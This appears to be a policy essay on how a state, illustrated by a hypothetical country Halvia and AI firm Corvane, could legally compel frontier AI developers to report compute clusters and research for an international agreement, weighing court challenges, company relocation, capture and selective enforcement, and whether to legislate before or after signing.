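Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a state much information about it. When the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special rights to information. American stock-market rules require listed companies to publicly disclose their capital spending and, normally, to report a material cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. But the rules often allow a company to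 keep a research discovery secret.

These sources would cover much of what Halvia has to report about Corvane's cluster, but not how the company divides its chips between training and other research. A cloud provider's bills do not normally record this split, and Corvane owns its machines anyway. To find out, Halvia needs a law that requires Corvane to disclose the split and someone competent to check the answer.

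### Where the powers run out

Companies can challenge such a law in court. In the United States, they would most likely argue that a reporting duty compels speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found part of a California law probably unconstitutional on this ground. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the judges thought this forced the companies to express opinions on disputed subjects.

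A list of data centres should be much safer, because it is factual and the company would give it to the government in confidence. A description of research lies somewhere in between. A developer asked to list its projects on training efficiency is reporting facts, but one asked which projects are dangerous has to make a judgement. Legislators who want the law to survive should ask only for facts, and the nuclear forms, with their short entries on purpose and location, are a reasonable model.

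In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses a secret it expressly promised to keep. The ruling does not stop a government from demanding the information, but it is another reason for the law to say openly, before anyone files a report, that a verifying body will see parts of the report.

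A company might also leave. Moving a data centre is slow and expensive, so a firm duty on large clusters should drive few existing ones away. New training runs are easier to move, because a developer can rent chips in another country, and a small research team can relocate easily. The EU deals with this by regulating access to its market, which a company would lose a lot of money by giving up, but a small country doesn't have a market that valuable. If Halvia alone imposed a heavy reporting law, Corvane could plausibly threaten to build its next cluster elsewhere. The threat would be much weaker if the neighbouring countries had signed the same agreement.

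Governments also depend on the companies they would be questioning. The Pentagon buys frontier models for classified work, and an agency that relies on one supplier will be reluctant to fine it. Trump's break with Anthropic shows that this dependence is limited as long as a rival can supply the models.

A state would also need expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring assessment before release is only as strong as the staff and tools of the federal centre that applies it. It suggests that with about five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Declarations would also depend on the staff who check them. Five or ten well-paid engineers who understood how a training cluster works could probably check the main entries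 for a whole country, but the companies they were checking would be trying to hire them.

Companies also help write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop. Legislators can hardly avoid consulting developers, who know the most about what a workable report would contain, but they should expect developers to propose definitions that suit themselves.

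Officials could use strong powers against companies they dislike. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it points to the administration's long fight with the company and the secrecy of the review process. Another article in Just Security warns that the National Security Agency can use a secret procedure to decide which models the process covers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* praises the June order but cautions that it could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

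Selective enforcement would make a country's declaration to other states less reliable, as well as harming the company singled out. A government might demand every detail from a developer it disliked and accept a single vague paragraph from one it favoured, giving the foreign recipient a misleading picture of who was doing what. A fixed threshold, measured in chips and written into the law, would leave officials less room to do this. Allowing more than one office to enforce the law would also help. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue over missing reports, so California could still sue a company that the federal government favoured.

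Finally, a government can give up powers it already has. Biden's reporting rules lasted less than 15 months because they rested on an executive order, which the next president could cancel. A statute is harder to undo, since Congress has to repeal it. But an administration hostile to the law could leave the relevant posts empty and the reports unread, and its treaty partners might notice only when the declarations contained less.

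### Before signing or afterwards

States with few powers over AI firms could acquire more before they sign an agreement or promise to acquire them later. One reason to wait is that a legislature is more willing to burden its own companies if it knows that foreign rivals will bear the same burden, and only a signed agreement can assure it of that. Waiting also avoids legislating twice, as Halvia's parliament would have to if it required reports from 50,000 chips upwards and the agreement then set the threshold at 10,000. And a government that acquires powers for an agreement that is never signed may use them for other purposes, as critics of the American system fear.

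The opposite case rests partly on the experience of the United States, which promised to declare its chemical industry before it had the power to make companies report, and submitted the declaration about three years late. In AI, a shorter delay could do more damage. The computing used for frontier training has been doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold in the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to start, and the first declarations would describe an industry very different from the one the negotiators had in mind.

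A government's lack of power over companies also affects what its negotiators ask for. A government that entered AI talks with as little authority over its companies as Germany and Japan described in the 1990s would have good reason to press for the same lighter duty, even for data centres it could easily have learned to count. A government that had already collected a year of reports could promise more with less risk, because it would know which questions companies could answer, how burdensome they were to answer, and how many sites lay above each possible threshold.

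A state has a stronger case for acting early to collect information than to control firms. A law requiring the owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location, size and users costs companies little, helps electricity planners as well as diplomats, and gives officials few ways to punish a critic. It could protect confidentiality, let officials examine records, impose serious fines for false answers and let the state share the figures under a future agreement. Licensing firms or letting foreign inspectors enter laboratories is a much larger step, and a parliament could reasonably refuse to take it until other countries had promised the same.

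A state can acquire those larger powers after it signs the agreement, as long as it has them before the agreement takes effect. Britain did this with its nuclear safeguards law. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not have to carry it out. The United States would need a similar interval between signing and the agreement taking effect, because American courts do not enforce most treaty promises against private companies until Congress has passed a law.

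Suppose Halvia already has the basic information law when it signs an agreement that includes the sample clause and a right of inspection. Its government then asks parliament for a law to admit inspectors, and Corvane lobbies against it. If parliament refuses, Halvia can postpone ratification, and the other parties will know that it isn't ready. Halvia will have broken no promise, and it can still give them its cluster list voluntarily. If it had ratified first, parliament's refusal would have put it in breach as soon as an inspector asked for access.
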